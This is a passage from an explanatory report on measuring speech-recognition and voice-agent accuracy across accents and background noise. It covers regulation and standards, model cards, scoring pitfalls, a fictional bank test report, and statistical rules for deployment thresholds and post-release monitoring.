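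These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. One stated reason was that the technical standards were late. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

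Many voice agents will probably fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the Annex III uses. An agent that interviews job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan could therefore be high-risk, while one that only transfers money for customers probably isn't. Annex III also includes emotion recognition, which might cover a call-centre system that infers anger from a caller's voice. The Act probably wouldn't apply to a British bank that serves only callers in Britain.

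One change in the July amendment could help with accent testing. Under strict safeguards, developers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias. The European Parliament and Council extended this permission to companies that use AI systems and to developers of other systems, but only in exceptional cases where the processing is strictly necessary. A bank in the EU would still need legal advice before asking its test speakers about their ethnicity.

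### European standards

A company can follow a European standard to show that it complies with the Act, but publication of the standard isn't enough. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first checks each standard against the law and, if it passes, submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. That reference creates a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

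*EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, announced the first published standard supporting the Act. EN 18286 covers quality management, meaning how a company organises and maintains its controls, in every sector. A bank could use it to set up a process for approving and storing test reports, but the standard does not provide a method for measuring errors in café noise.

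The standards on accuracy and robustness are at a much earlier stage, and their numbering has changed. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), from the Serbian standards institute ISS, listed draft prEN 18229-2 as "Accuracy and robustness", with comments closing in January 2026. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's Luxembourg data sheet, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), listed Part 2 as "Transparency". The German standards institute has separate project pages for Part 4, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness, and both projects began on 4 August 2026.

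Older guidance can mislead a buyer. For example, a robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, still refers to Part 2 as the coming standard on accuracy and robustness. The guide isn't legally binding, and AESIA plans to update it. If a vendor says its recogniser follows "prEN 18229-2", the bank should ask for the title and date of the draft. The planned accuracy standard is also not specific to any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, so it is unlikely to settle whether "um" counts as a word.

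### International drafts

The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 (ISO/IEC, 2025), on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, comes closer to the practical problems of speech testing. The draft, dated December 2025, was still open to change. It would require an organisation to document the conditions a system is meant for, the difficulties it should withstand and, where the test method needs it, how the system should respond to those difficulties.

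One of its examples is a recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany. Background speech and cheap microphones count as difficulties inside the intended domain, while Austrian German lies outside it. Testing on Austrian speakers is still useful, because buyers learn what to expect if they use the recogniser in Vienna.

An organisation can affect how a bad result looks by choosing how to define the system's domain. If a bank defines its domain as "English-speaking customers in Britain", a high error rate for Scottish callers is a failure within the domain, but if it defines the domain as "Southern English", the same error rate becomes extra information about an unsupported accent. The bank should define the domain from its list of customers before anyone sees a score.

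ISO/IEC also treat a change in the mix of speakers as a robustness concern. Suppose a recogniser has a WER of 10% for men and 5% for women. With equal numbers of words from each, the average is 7.5%. If men supply 80% of the words, the average rises to 9%, though the recogniser hasn't changed. Readers can calculate the WER for their own mix of callers if a report gives both group scores, but not if it gives only the average.

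The draft would require testers to measure each difficulty separately where possible, then in meaningful combinations. If engineers later move the system to hardware that rounds calculations differently, the organisation would have to consider the effect on robustness. After launch, it would also have to collect new data from real use regularly and check the system against the same thresholds, more often where the risks are higher. A bank, for example, would therefore need to keep the original noise settings and scoring program, because a change in the text normaliser could look like a change in the recogniser.

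In one of the draft's methods, a system counts as robust if its performance drops by less than a threshold the organisation sets in advance. The draft doesn't specify a value for the threshold. This rule has the same weakness as reporting WER degradation alone. With a threshold of five points, the invented System B from the first café comparison would count as robust and System A wouldn't, even though A makes fewer errors in the café. The organisation can avoid this by also reporting the error rate under each condition.

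Another draft standard, ISO/IEC 23282, covers the accuracy of systems that process human language. Its contents list, published by the German standards institute DIN (2026), includes WER, character error rate, and methods for evaluating speech detection and for working out who spoke when. The deadline for comments is 4 November 2026, according to a notice from the Finnish standards association (SFS, *ISO/IEC DIS 23282*, 2026).

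The most helpful part of this draft could be its requirements for implementing each metric, which StandICT.eu's *ISO/IEC DIS 23282 AI* lists in its scope. Naming WER in a standard changes little if two companies can still normalise numbers differently. Requiring them to publish their normalisation rules would make their scores much easier to compare.

A technical report from ISO (2002) defined terms for testing speech systems, including "objective assessment", which typically uses recorded speech and needs no human listeners during the measurement. These definitions evidently didn't lead to agreement on how to report a score.

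### Telephone tests and scoring tools

The telecommunications industry has its own methods for testing phones in noise. ITU-T, the telecoms standards arm of the United Nations, publishes Recommendation P.835 for systems that suppress noise. Listeners rate the speech, the intrusiveness of the background and the overall quality, each on a five-point scale. ETSI, a European standards body, describes in TS 103 224 how to reproduce recorded noise in a laboratory using loudspeakers placed around the phone.

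The ETSI method would suit a bank that wants its test to include the phone's own processing, because the noise reaches the real microphone. The ITU-T ratings are less useful for predicting recognition errors. In the hospital-noise tests described earlier, noise suppression designed to make speech pleasant for people nearly tripled Whisper's error rate, so a high listener rating is not evidence of a low WER.

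The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distributes sclite, a free program that aligns transcripts and counts errors. Testers can set it to treat words such as "um" as optional. Different settings can produce different results from the same transcripts, so a report should state the settings as well as the program. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework advises organisations to document test sets, metrics and tools, and the limits on how far the results apply beyond the tested conditions, but it has no section on accents or background noise.

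| Rule or tool | Status in December 2026 | Whom or what it covers | Metric | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, but duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | High-risk AI systems | Developer chooses and declares it | None |
| EN 18286 | Published standard | Organisations that provide AI systems | None for speech | None for speech |
| prEN 18229, Parts 4 and 5 | Projects begun in August 2026 | Organisations that sell AI systems or put them into service | Not settled | Not settled |
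| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Draft from December 2025 | Neural networks | Performance drop, failure rate and others | Organisation sets it in advance |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Draft, comment period over | Systems that process human language | WER and many others | None in its stated scope |
| ITU-T P.835 | Voluntary method | Systems with noise suppression | Listener ratings | None |
| ETSI TS 103 224 | Voluntary method | Phones and similar devices | Noise set-up only | None |
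| NIST's sclite | Free software | Any recogniser | WER | None |
| NIST's risk framework | Voluntary guidance | Any organisation using AI | None for speech | None |

Research norms fill some of the gaps. Dahal and Dahal write that a fully reproducible release of their Nepali-accented test should include the reference transcripts, normalisation rules and scoring scripts along with the audio. No law requires researchers to release these materials, and journals and conferences differ in what they ask for. But a result published without them is hard to check, so a bank can reasonably give it less weight.

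### What developers disclose

Developers often publish a model card or system card that describes a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. For a speech recogniser, the most prominent result is usually its WER on LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook readings. Dahal and Dahal compared four of these LibriSpeech figures, from older models, with results on their Nepali-accented recordings.

| Recogniser | WER on the developer's card | WER on Nepali-accented English |
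|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Conformer Small | 3.70% | 46.00% |
| Whisper Small | 3.43% | 55.00% |
| Nvidia Conformer Large | 2.20% | 38.30% |
| Whisper Large | 3.00% | 38.15% |

The figures on the model cards would have been a poor guide to choosing between these models. Whisper Small has a slightly better figure on its card than Conformer Small but did nine points worse on the accented speech. The two large models did almost equally well on that speech, although Nvidia's has the better figure on its card. The gap between the two columns doesn't isolate the effect of accent, but comparisons within the second column are more reliable because all four models transcribed the same recordings.

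Some cards contain more. Nvidia's 2025 card for Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 gives WER at several levels of added noise and for audio converted to telephone quality, which is useful to a bank with callers on bad lines. Nvidia breaks these results down by dataset but not by accent. OpenAI warns in its Whisper card that accuracy varies between accents and dialects, but doesn't quantify the difference. A bank can't tell from the card whether transcripts of Scottish callers might contain one extra error per hundred words or twenty.

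For informal speech, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of GPT‑Live‑1 reports a 30-point gain over GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full Duplex Bench. A buyer can't compare this gain with Nvidia's noise results or the Whisper warning, because each is based on a different measurement. To compare the systems, the buyer has to run them on the same recordings.

OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, now of historical interest, covered topics that a speech recogniser's card usually omits. OpenAI compared the model's answers to questions in its own preset voices with its answers to questions in voices from many countries, and found the latter marginally but not significantly worse. The accent test used synthesised questions, which are probably easier than real calls. OpenAI reported only anecdotal evidence that poor audio, background sound and echo could weaken the model's safety behaviour. It gave no graded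 noise levels, so nobody could repeat the noise finding or tell how loud the background had to be.

If a card omits a number, the developer may not have run the test, or may have run it and left out the result. A buyer can ask which. Every system is robust to some noise, so the answer matters more than a general assurance that the model is "robust to noise".

### Settings that change the score

A model's name and a test set don't fully identify an experiment, because results can also depend on how the prompt is worded. When Tay and colleagues tested ten equivalent prompts, as described earlier, the standard deviation of Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate on Chinese speech was 8.3 points for older adults and 46.1 points for children.

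In the main comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error rate of 58.6% for Chinese children, between Gemini 3 Pro's 55.3% and Scribe V1's 65.1%. A differently worded prompt could easily have moved it past either model. The choice of prompt hardly mattered for English speakers, so a developer who tried several prompts only in English would not have noticed the problem.

A report should list the score for each prompt, because very different sets of scores can have the same standard deviation. A standard deviation of 46.1 points across ten prompts could arise if nine gave the same error rate and the tenth a rate about 150 points higher, which is possible because error rates can exceed 100%. A bank would then need only to avoid that one wording. The same standard deviation could also arise if five prompts gave one error rate and the other five a rate about 92 points higher, in which case the bank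 would have to test every wording it considered.

The report should also state when the tester chose the main prompt. If a vendor tries ten prompts on the test recordings and publishes the best result, that result is too optimistic, just as it would be if the vendor picked the best of 20 versions on a secret test. The vendor should choose the prompt on one set of speakers and measure the final score on others. Running the same prompt several times would also help separate the effect of wording from the model's randomness, which may cause some of the variation.

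A report should state how the audio was split as well as what prompts were used. Feeding Qwen3-ASR audio in one-second chunks hurt its accuracy mainly for Scottish speakers, and cutting calls into 30-second blocks quadrupled Whisper's error rate. Without these details, a buyer couldn't reproduce the results and might choose the wrong system.

### A specimen report

The example below describes a fictional bank's test of a fictional voice agent, and all the figures are made up. It combines practices from the drafts and studies above, but no standards body has approved it.

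| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Northgate Voice 2.3, a cascade; recogniser, language model and synthesiser versions of 28 October 2026 |
| Test | 9–20 November 2026, by the bank's own staff; the vendor had no access to the recordings |
| Intended callers | Adults in Great Britain who speak English on a mobile or landline |
| Speakers | 120 paid volunteers aged 18–79, in three groups of 40 with similar ages and equal numbers of men and women; accent labels from their own descriptions |
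| Speech | 30 transfer requests from each speaker, in their own words, recorded in quiet rooms on their own phones |
| Audio path | Phone recording, then added noise, then the G.711 landline codec, then the live system with its usual speech detector |
| Distortion | Noise from 12 cafés at SNRs of 10 and 5 dB, with speech power measured only while the caller talks; the same noise clip for a request at both levels |
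| Reference transcripts | Verbatim, by two people working separately, with a third to settle disagreements |
| Normaliser | The bank's script, version 1.4, attached; ignores capitals, punctuation, "um" and "uh", and treats "15" and "fifteen" as equal |
| Prompt | Full text attached, fixed before the test; five rewordings gave 95.9% to 96.8% correct transfers on 600 quiet requests |
| Intervals | 95%, from resampling whole speakers, with paired samples for WER degradation |
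| Exclusions | 17 of 3,600 recordings, all failed uploads; no speaker removed for a high error rate, including one Scottish speaker with a WER of 44% at 5 dB |
| Pass marks | Fixed on 2 November, before the test, and attached |

A transfer counts as correct if the amount and payee waiting for the caller's approval in a test copy of the bank's database are both right. The main results, with intervals in brackets, are:

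| | Southern English | Scottish | English as a second language |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER, quiet | 5.1% (4.2–6.0) | 7.4% (6.0–8.8) | 8.9% (7.0–10.8) |
| WER, café at 10 dB | 7.2% (6.0–8.4) | 10.6% (8.7–12.5) | 12.3% (10.0–14.6) |
| WER, café at 5 dB | 11.8% (9.9–13.7) | 17.9% (15.1–20.7) | 19.6% (16.5–22.7) |
| WER degradation, quiet to 5 dB | 6.7 points (5.5–7.9) | 10.5 points (8.6–12.4) | 10.7 points (8.5–12.9) |
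| Correct transfer, quiet | 97.8% (96.8–98.8) | 96.4% (95.1–97.7) | 95.1% (93.6–96.6) |
| Correct transfer, 5 dB | 93.5% (91.6–95.4) | 88.7% (86.2–91.2) | 86.9% (84.1–89.7) |
| Wrong transfer, 5 dB | 1.9% (1.0–2.8) | 3.9% (2.5–5.3) | 4.3% (2.8–5.8) |

In the remaining requests at 5 dB, the agent asked a question and prepared nothing. The testers counted these separately from wrong transfers because a question delays the caller by a few seconds, while a wrong transfer could cost money.

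Each speaker also recorded two requests in a quiet room, each once fluently and once with a correction such as "fifty, sorry, fifteen". The agent prepared the correct transfer for 232 of the 240 fluent versions and 200 of the 240 corrected ones, a drop of 13.3 points (8.4–18.2). Given 500 clips without speech, each one to thirty seconds long, the recogniser produced text for six, or 1.2% (0.6–2.6).

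The bank did not test children, Welsh or Northern English accents, callers who switch languages, lost packets, bystanders or deliberate attacks. It added the café noise after the phones had processed the speech, so the results don't reflect how the phones would suppress noise in a real café or how people raise their voices there. Each request was a single recording, so the test doesn't show whether callers could answer the agent's questions over the same noise.

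## Turning test results into deployment thresholds

To act on test results, a bank needs deployment thresholds, which are scores or conditions it uses to decide whether, where or with what safeguards it may use a system. The most direct thresholds are based on how often callers complete their tasks. Testing whole calls is slow, however, so a bank may want to set a threshold for the speech recogniser's score instead. That makes sense only if the score predicts whether callers complete their tasks.

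### Transcript scores and completed tasks

In EVA-Bench, Bogavelli and colleagues found that a recogniser's accuracy on critical values predicted task completion well. Across the seven cascades they tested, the linear correlation between the two was 0.93. Cascades that transcribed fewer than 70% of the values correctly completed 37% of their tasks, while the others completed 60%.

A bank shouldn't treat 70% as a natural pass mark. With only seven systems, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.99, and the systems differed in more than their recognisers. Two of the cascades used the same recogniser, Nova-3, but one completed 61% of tasks with GPT-5.4 and the other 47% with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. If the better recognisers were paired with better language models, the language models would account for some of the correlation.

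The NatWest study avoids this problem by giving every transcript to the same language model. The model had to turn a spoken question about spending into a tool call with five fields, such as the time period, and Haq and colleagues counted an exact match only if all five were right. Across eleven versions of the recognisers, the correlation between WER and exact matches was −0.93. These are five of the versions, averaged over clean and degraded audio:

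| Recogniser | WER | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, whole recordings | 11.1% | 73.7% |
| Cohere | 15.3% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron, further trained, long look-ahead | 16.1% | 67.9% |
| Nemotron, original, long look-ahead | 18.2% | 66.5% |
| Nemotron, original, short look-ahead | 20.0% | 64.6% |

(Look-ahead is how much of the following audio the recogniser waits for before it writes a word, so a longer one means slower replies.)

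In this range, exact matches fell by about one percentage point for each one-point rise in WER. A bank could make a similar table for its own candidates and use it to convert a target for task performance into a WER target. For these questions and this language model, 70% exact matches would require a WER of about 15%.

For Scottish speakers, the correlation was only −0.29, against −0.87 to −0.98 for the other three groups. Haq and colleagues attribute the weak correlation largely to one version, Qwen3-ASR with audio in one-second chunks, whose WER jumped for Scottish speakers. With eleven versions, one outlier can have a large effect, and the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.76 to +0.38. The result therefore doesn't show that recognition errors are harmless to Scottish callers.

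The same version shows how a WER limit can reject a usable system. In loud competing speech, its WER reached 49.8%, but 67% of its tool calls were still exact matches because most of the errors were extra filler words. It preserved "groceries" 86.8% of the time, compared with 76.3% for Whisper Turbo, which had a lower WER with the same competing speech.

Serious errors can also occur when WER is low. On clean audio, the average WER was 6.0%, but 21.9% of the tool calls were wrong. Only about a sixth of the wrong calls were abstentions, in which the model made no call and the customer could try again. Some recognisers turned "60" into "sixteen" or "six", so a customer who asked about the last 60 days would get a confident answer about 16 or 6 days. WER is good enough to eliminate weak candidates, but the final choice needs a task test that counts wrong actions separately from requests to repeat.

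### Pass marks already in use

Microsoft's *Test accuracy of a custom speech model* describes a WER of 5–10% as good and ready to use, 20% as acceptable though the model might need more training, and 30% or more as poor. Microsoft gives no basis for these figures. The clean recordings in the NatWest study fall in the "ready to use" band, despite the many wrong tool calls.

Microsoft also asks for between 30 minutes and five hours of representative test audio. Half an hour at 150 words a minute is about 4,500 words, which is enough for a rough average but far too few to compare several accents in several kinds of noise.

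Amazon tests Alexa devices made by other companies. In *An Amazon technical expert provides three acoustic certification-related tips*, Pinzon (2023) describes tests near the device and across a room, in silence, with background noise, and while the device plays audio. The tests measure how often the device misses the wake word "Alexa", wakes by mistake, and responds correctly.

*Measuring Acoustic Performance of Voice Assistance* (Berol, 2022) reports that one of Amazon's original limits allowed a device to wake by mistake no more than three times during a 24-hour recording. Berol, who used to manage the certification programme, says Amazon based the test period on the number of wakes it expected to permit in a week. This ties the limit to what a household would tolerate, which is a better basis than Microsoft offers. The current limits are hard for outsiders to compare because developers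 have to log in to get the acoustic checklists, according to Amazon's *Self-test Your AVS Device*.

A device can pass a test even if its average false-wake rate exceeds a sensible limit. If false wakes occur at random, a device that averages six a day has about a 15% chance of producing three or fewer in one 24-hour test.

Canada's broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, legally requires live English television captions to score at least 98 under the NER model (*TV Access for People who are Deaf or Hard of Hearing*). The model deducts more for errors that change the meaning than for trivial ones. In its original form, it deducts 0.25, 0.5 or 1 point for each error in a hundred words. Eight minor errors in a hundred words would therefore still give a score of 98, so the rule is quite different from a maximum WER of 2%.

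Canada took years to settle on this measure. It had an accuracy standard from 2012, but the Canadian Association of the Deaf's *Live Captioning Research Project Final Report* (CAD-ASC, 2024) calls the original method of assessing it "ineffective and unworkable". Broadcasters and caption users agreed in 2015 to look for a better one. The CRTC (2016) then suspended its 95% requirement for live programmes while a working group tried an alternative, and the CRTC (2019) proposed the level of 98 with certified evaluators.

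| Pass mark | What it measures | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: WER of 5–10% is "ready to use" | All words equally | None |
| Amazon's original limit: three false wakes in 24 hours | Unwanted activations | Wakes permitted in a week |
| CRTC: at least 98 for live English captions | Errors weighted by how much they matter | Followed a trial of the method |
| CRTC: target of 85% for live French captions | Caption accuracy | None |
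| CRTC: target of 100% for pre-recorded captions | Caption accuracy, including spelling | None |

The CRTC specifies the NER method only for live English, so the 98 and the 85% are not comparable. A voice agent could meet any standard in the table and still send Anna £50 instead of £15. The Canadian example is useful mainly because the people affected helped find a workable measure before the regulator set the number.

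### The P90 elbow

A tester can also look for the level of distortion at which a system starts to fail badly. Tay and colleagues find it with the P90 elbow, the level on a severity ladder at which the P90 error (the WER that the worst tenth of utterances exceed) starts to rise much faster. They suggest using the elbow to limit the distortion a system should accept, or to decide when it should decline to transcribe.

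Finding the elbow takes a definition of "much faster", and there isn't a standard one. *On a Notion of Outliers Based on Ratios of Order Statistics* (2022) notes that most methods look for the point of greatest curvature. A simple version rescales both the distortion and the P90 error to run from 0 to 1. The elbow is then the level with the largest value of:

rescaled distortion − rescaled P90 error

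Suppose a recogniser's P90 error is 10% without echo, 14% at an RT60 of 0.4 seconds, 22% at 0.8, 30% at 1.2 and 70% at 1.6. These invented results give a different elbow for each of three ladders:

| Echo levels tested (seconds) | P90 elbow |
|---|---|
| 0, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 | 1.2 |

On the middle ladder, for example, 0.8 seconds is halfway along the distortion scale, but the error has risen by only 12 of its eventual 60 points. The difference between these two fractions is 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.3, the largest on that ladder. Adding a test at 1.2 seconds gives a difference of 0.75 − 0.33, or about 0.42, so the elbow moves there, even though the recogniser is the same in all three rows.

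The detection program's settings can also change the result. *Do Data Center Network Metrics Predict Application-Facing Performance?* (2024) varied the sensitivity of a common elbow-finding method in 1,520 cases from computer networks. The change had no effect in 82% of them, but in the others the elbow moved or disappeared. A report that gives an elbow should therefore also state the ladder, the program and its settings.

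A more basic problem for a bank is that an elbow marks where errors start rising faster, whether or not they were already unacceptable. One system could have a P90 error of 60% at its elbow, and another could have 5%. A fixed limit avoids this. If the bank decides that the P90 error must stay below 25%, the invented recogniser passes at 0.8 seconds and fails at 1.2, and adding or removing other test levels doesn't change either result. The elbow is still useful for deciding where to add more test levels.

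The worst tenth of utterances may also come from a few speakers. Before attributing the failures to echo, the tester should check whether the same speakers account for most of them at every echo level.

### When to ask the caller to confirm

Some errors are tolerable if the agent checks before acting. In the delivery example from Ivry and colleagues, asking for the street number takes the user one extra turn. Asking every time would annoy people, so the bank needs a rule for when to ask.

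Let p be the probability that the agent has misunderstood the request. If it acts immediately, the expected cost is p times the cost of a wrong action. If it asks, and the answer always reveals a mistake, the cost is that of asking. It should therefore confirm when:

p × cost of a wrong action > cost of asking

or, equivalently:

p > cost of asking / cost of a wrong action

If a wrong transfer costs 40 times as much as a question, the threshold is 1/40, or 2.5%. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, 900 have a 1% chance of being wrong and 100 have a 10% chance. The expected costs of three policies are:

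| Policy | Questions | Wrong transfers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 19 × 40 = 760 | 760 |
| Always ask | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Ask when p is above 2.5% | 100 | 9 × 40 = 360 | 460 |

The cost estimates are the weakest part of the calculation. A bank can estimate staff time and refunds fairly well, but its figure for lost trust is largely a guess. It can check how much that guess matters by trying different values. If a wrong transfer costs 20 times as much as a question, the threshold rises to 5%, and at 400 times it falls to 0.25%. For a £5,000 payment, the agent should probably ask every time.

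Confirmation doesn't catch every mistake. A caller may say "yes" without listening, or the recogniser may mishear "no". If the question catches only a share c of the errors, the rule becomes:

p > cost of asking / (c × cost of a wrong action)

If the confirmation question catches 80% of errors, the threshold rises from 2.5% to about 3.1%, because each question prevents less harm. "Shall I send fifteen pounds, that's one five, to Anna?" should catch more errors than "Is that right?", because the caller can hear the amount.

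The agent also needs a realistic estimate of p. Many recognisers give a confidence score, but transcripts that score 98% may not have a 2% error rate. The bank can test this by collecting 1,000 requests with scores near 98% and counting the errors. If it finds 50 instead of the expected 20, the agent should treat that score as a 5% risk and check with the caller. The bank should repeat the test for noisy calls and for each accent, because a score that is accurate for Southern English speakers may be too high for Scottish ones.

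Group averages are a poor substitute for per-request estimates. In the fictional Northgate test, 1.9% of Southern English requests and 3.9% of Scottish ones led to a wrong transfer in loud café noise. A rule that used these averages would question every Scottish caller and no Southern English callers, though the system handled most requests from both groups correctly.

### How many error-free trials are enough

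A bank might want evidence that fewer than 1% of transfers are wrong. Suppose the true rate is exactly 1% and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no errors in n trials is 0.99^n. To support a rate below 1% with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

0.99^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1

The bank therefore needs 299 trials without an error. By an approximation called the rule of three, zero errors in n trials supports an error rate below about 3/n.

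Smaller tests support much weaker claims. *CRAB-H* (2026), a proposed certification scheme for autonomous healthcare systems, requires testing on at least 15 simulated events in which a patient loses balance, with no misses. It states that a perfect result supports only the claim that the miss rate is below about 19%, and calls for operators to keep collecting evidence after release.

Demanding a perfect score has a drawback, because a good system can easily fail by bad luck. A bank can allow a few errors if it runs more trials. Each row below supports the same claim, a rate below 1% with 95% confidence:

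| Errors allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% |

The bank has to choose a row before the test. If it starts with 299 trials, sees one error and then extends the test to 473, it gives a bad system a second chance to pass, and the confidence falls below 95%.

The requirement applies to each speaker group separately. If a test has 100 error-free requests from each of three groups, the 300 requests together support an error rate below 1% for that mixture of callers, but only a rate below about 3% for any one group. Supporting a rate below 1% for every group takes 299 error-free trials per group, or 897 in all, and 1,794 if each group is tested in both quiet and noise.

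If every group has to pass, the bank doesn't need the Holm correction for multiple comparisons. A group with a true error rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance of wrongly approving the whole system is also at most 5%. However, requiring every group to pass makes good systems fail more often. A system with a true error rate of 0.1% in every group would pass all three tests only 41% of the time.

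Requests from the same speaker aren't independent, so the safest design uses one request from each of 299 speakers per group. With ten requests per speaker and a correlation of 0.05 between one person's errors, the formula for effective sample size gives roughly 434 requests from 44 speakers. This design is much cheaper, but the bank would have to estimate the correlation from an earlier test.

### Average, worst-group and per-condition thresholds

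The same test results can lead to a pass or a fail depending on how the bank combines them. Suppose the pass mark for Northgate's agent is 90% correct transfers. The bank's callers are 80% Southern English, 15% Scottish and 5% speakers of English as a second language, and a fifth of calls from each group come from places as noisy as the 5 dB café.

| Threshold | Score to compare with 90% | Result |
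|---|---|---|
| Average over all calls | 96.5% | Pass |
| Worst group, averaged over quiet and noise | 93.5% (second language) | Pass |
| Every group in every condition | 86.9% (second language, noise) | Fail |

An average threshold works for estimating the total number of failed calls, and so how many staff the bank needs. But second-language speakers make up only 5% of callers, so their success rate could fall by 20 points while the average fell by just one. A worst-group threshold prevents such a drop from going unnoticed. However, a group's good results in quiet conditions can still offset its failures in noise, so the bank also needs the third rule.

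The choice of score can change which group a system appears to serve worst. For the chunked version of Qwen3-ASR, Scottish speakers had by far the highest WER. Yet for every model in the NatWest study, the "Other British" group had the fewest exact matches under most individual conditions. A bank that looked only at WER might spend money improving the system for the wrong group, so worst-group thresholds should use task results where possible.

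Chance also tends to make the lowest score too low. If four groups do equally well and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the lowest of the four will be about 2 points too low on average. This bias is larger when the groups are small. The bank can set levels for approval and rejection in advance, approving a group if its whole confidence interval is above the mark, rejecting it if the whole interval is below, and testing more speakers if the interval includes the mark. At 5 dB, Northgate's interval for second-language speakers is 84.1–89.7%, which is entirely below the mark, so that group fails. The Scottish interval of 86.2–91.2% includes the mark, so the bank would need to test more Scottish speakers.

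A system that fails under one condition may still be usable under others. The bank could let the agent make transfers on quiet calls. On noisy calls, the agent could ask the caller to type the amount or have staff take over the call. This requires a live estimate of noise, which the bank should also test. Restricting the service by accent would be much harder to defend, because it would give some customers worse service for the way they speak.

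### Checks after release

A bank has to keep measuring the agent's performance after customers start using it, because it can't anticipate every phone, background noise and phrasing. With customers' consent, it can have people transcribe a random sample of calls and compare the transcripts with what the agent did. The sample must include calls that seemed to go well, since a wrong transfer may look like a success until the customer checks the account.

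Reviewing only random calls wastes effort when errors are rare. A bank can check a larger share of the calls likely to contain errors, as long as it weights the results by the size of each group. Suppose 500 of 10,000 calls ended with a handover to staff. Reviewers check 100 of these at random and find 30 with a serious error, then check a random 100 of the other 9,500 and find two. The weighted estimate is 150 + 190 = 340 calls with a serious error, or 3.4% of all calls.

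estimated error rate = (500 × 30% + 9,500 × 2%) / 10,000 = 3.4%

Without the weights, the bank would report 32 errors in 200 calls, or 16%. The weighted estimate is still uncertain, because more than half of it comes from the two errors in ordinary calls.

Repeat requests and handovers are easier to count, and the bank can track them for every call, but changes in either are ambiguous. More repeat requests could mean that recognition has got worse or that the agent now asks for confirmation when it should, so a rise is a reason to listen to calls from that day. Fewer handovers could mean that the agent has improved or that callers can no longer find a way to reach a person.

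The bank should decide in advance which changes will trigger action. For example, Amazon's *New Works with Alexa setup and reliability standards* (2025) limits two kinds of technical error in smart-home devices to 3% of requests over a rolling 30 days. These errors are unrelated to speech accuracy, but the bank could easily copy the design. However, a 30-day average responds slowly. If the error rate jumped from 1% to 10% overnight, the average would take about a week to pass 3%, so a bank moving money should also watch the daily rate.

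#### Retesting after updates

A supplier may update the recogniser or language model without changing the product's name. The bank should ask for fixed versions and notice of changes, and replay a standard set of recordings after each change. Comparing the old and new versions call by call is more informative than comparing their averages. If an update fixes 12 requests and breaks nine others, the number handled correctly rises by three, but nine kinds of request that used to work may now fail.

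Ivry and colleagues also recommend testing on cases the engineers didn't use while making the change, because an improvement may apply only to the recordings they tuned it on. A bank that keeps reusing its acceptance test has the same problem and needs to add new speakers to the test from time to time.

A test can stop working when the product changes. Berol describes an Alexa test that used the request "Remind me to buy Panasonic ear bud headphones". Alexa used to add the headphones to a to-do list and repeat the name, so testers could tell whether it had understood. After Amazon introduced reminders, devices without the feature replied that they didn't support reminders, which no longer showed whether they had recognised the whole request. Testers should therefore keep recordings and logs, and investigate a sudden drop in scores before blaming the recogniser.

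#### Callers who give up

Figures from completed calls leave out the people the agent served worst. In this invented example, the bank first looks only at callers who stayed to the end:

| | Callers | Gave up | Correct transfers | Success among those who stayed | Success among all callers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern English | 1,000 | 50 | 893 | 94% | 89% |
| Scottish | 1,000 | 200 | 760 | 95% | 76% |

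The agent appears to work slightly better for Scottish callers because the figures leave out those who had the most trouble. Ivry and colleagues count abandoned and timed-out attempts in their scores for this reason. A bank should do the same, and transcribe a sample of the abandoned calls to separate people who gave up from those who got the answer they wanted.

Some customers will stop calling, and then even the abandonment rate improves. The bank can look for customers who used only the app or a branch after a failed call, and ask a few of them why. It can also invite volunteers with a range of accents to call the live agent every few months. Because the bank chooses these callers, their results don't depend on which customers still call.
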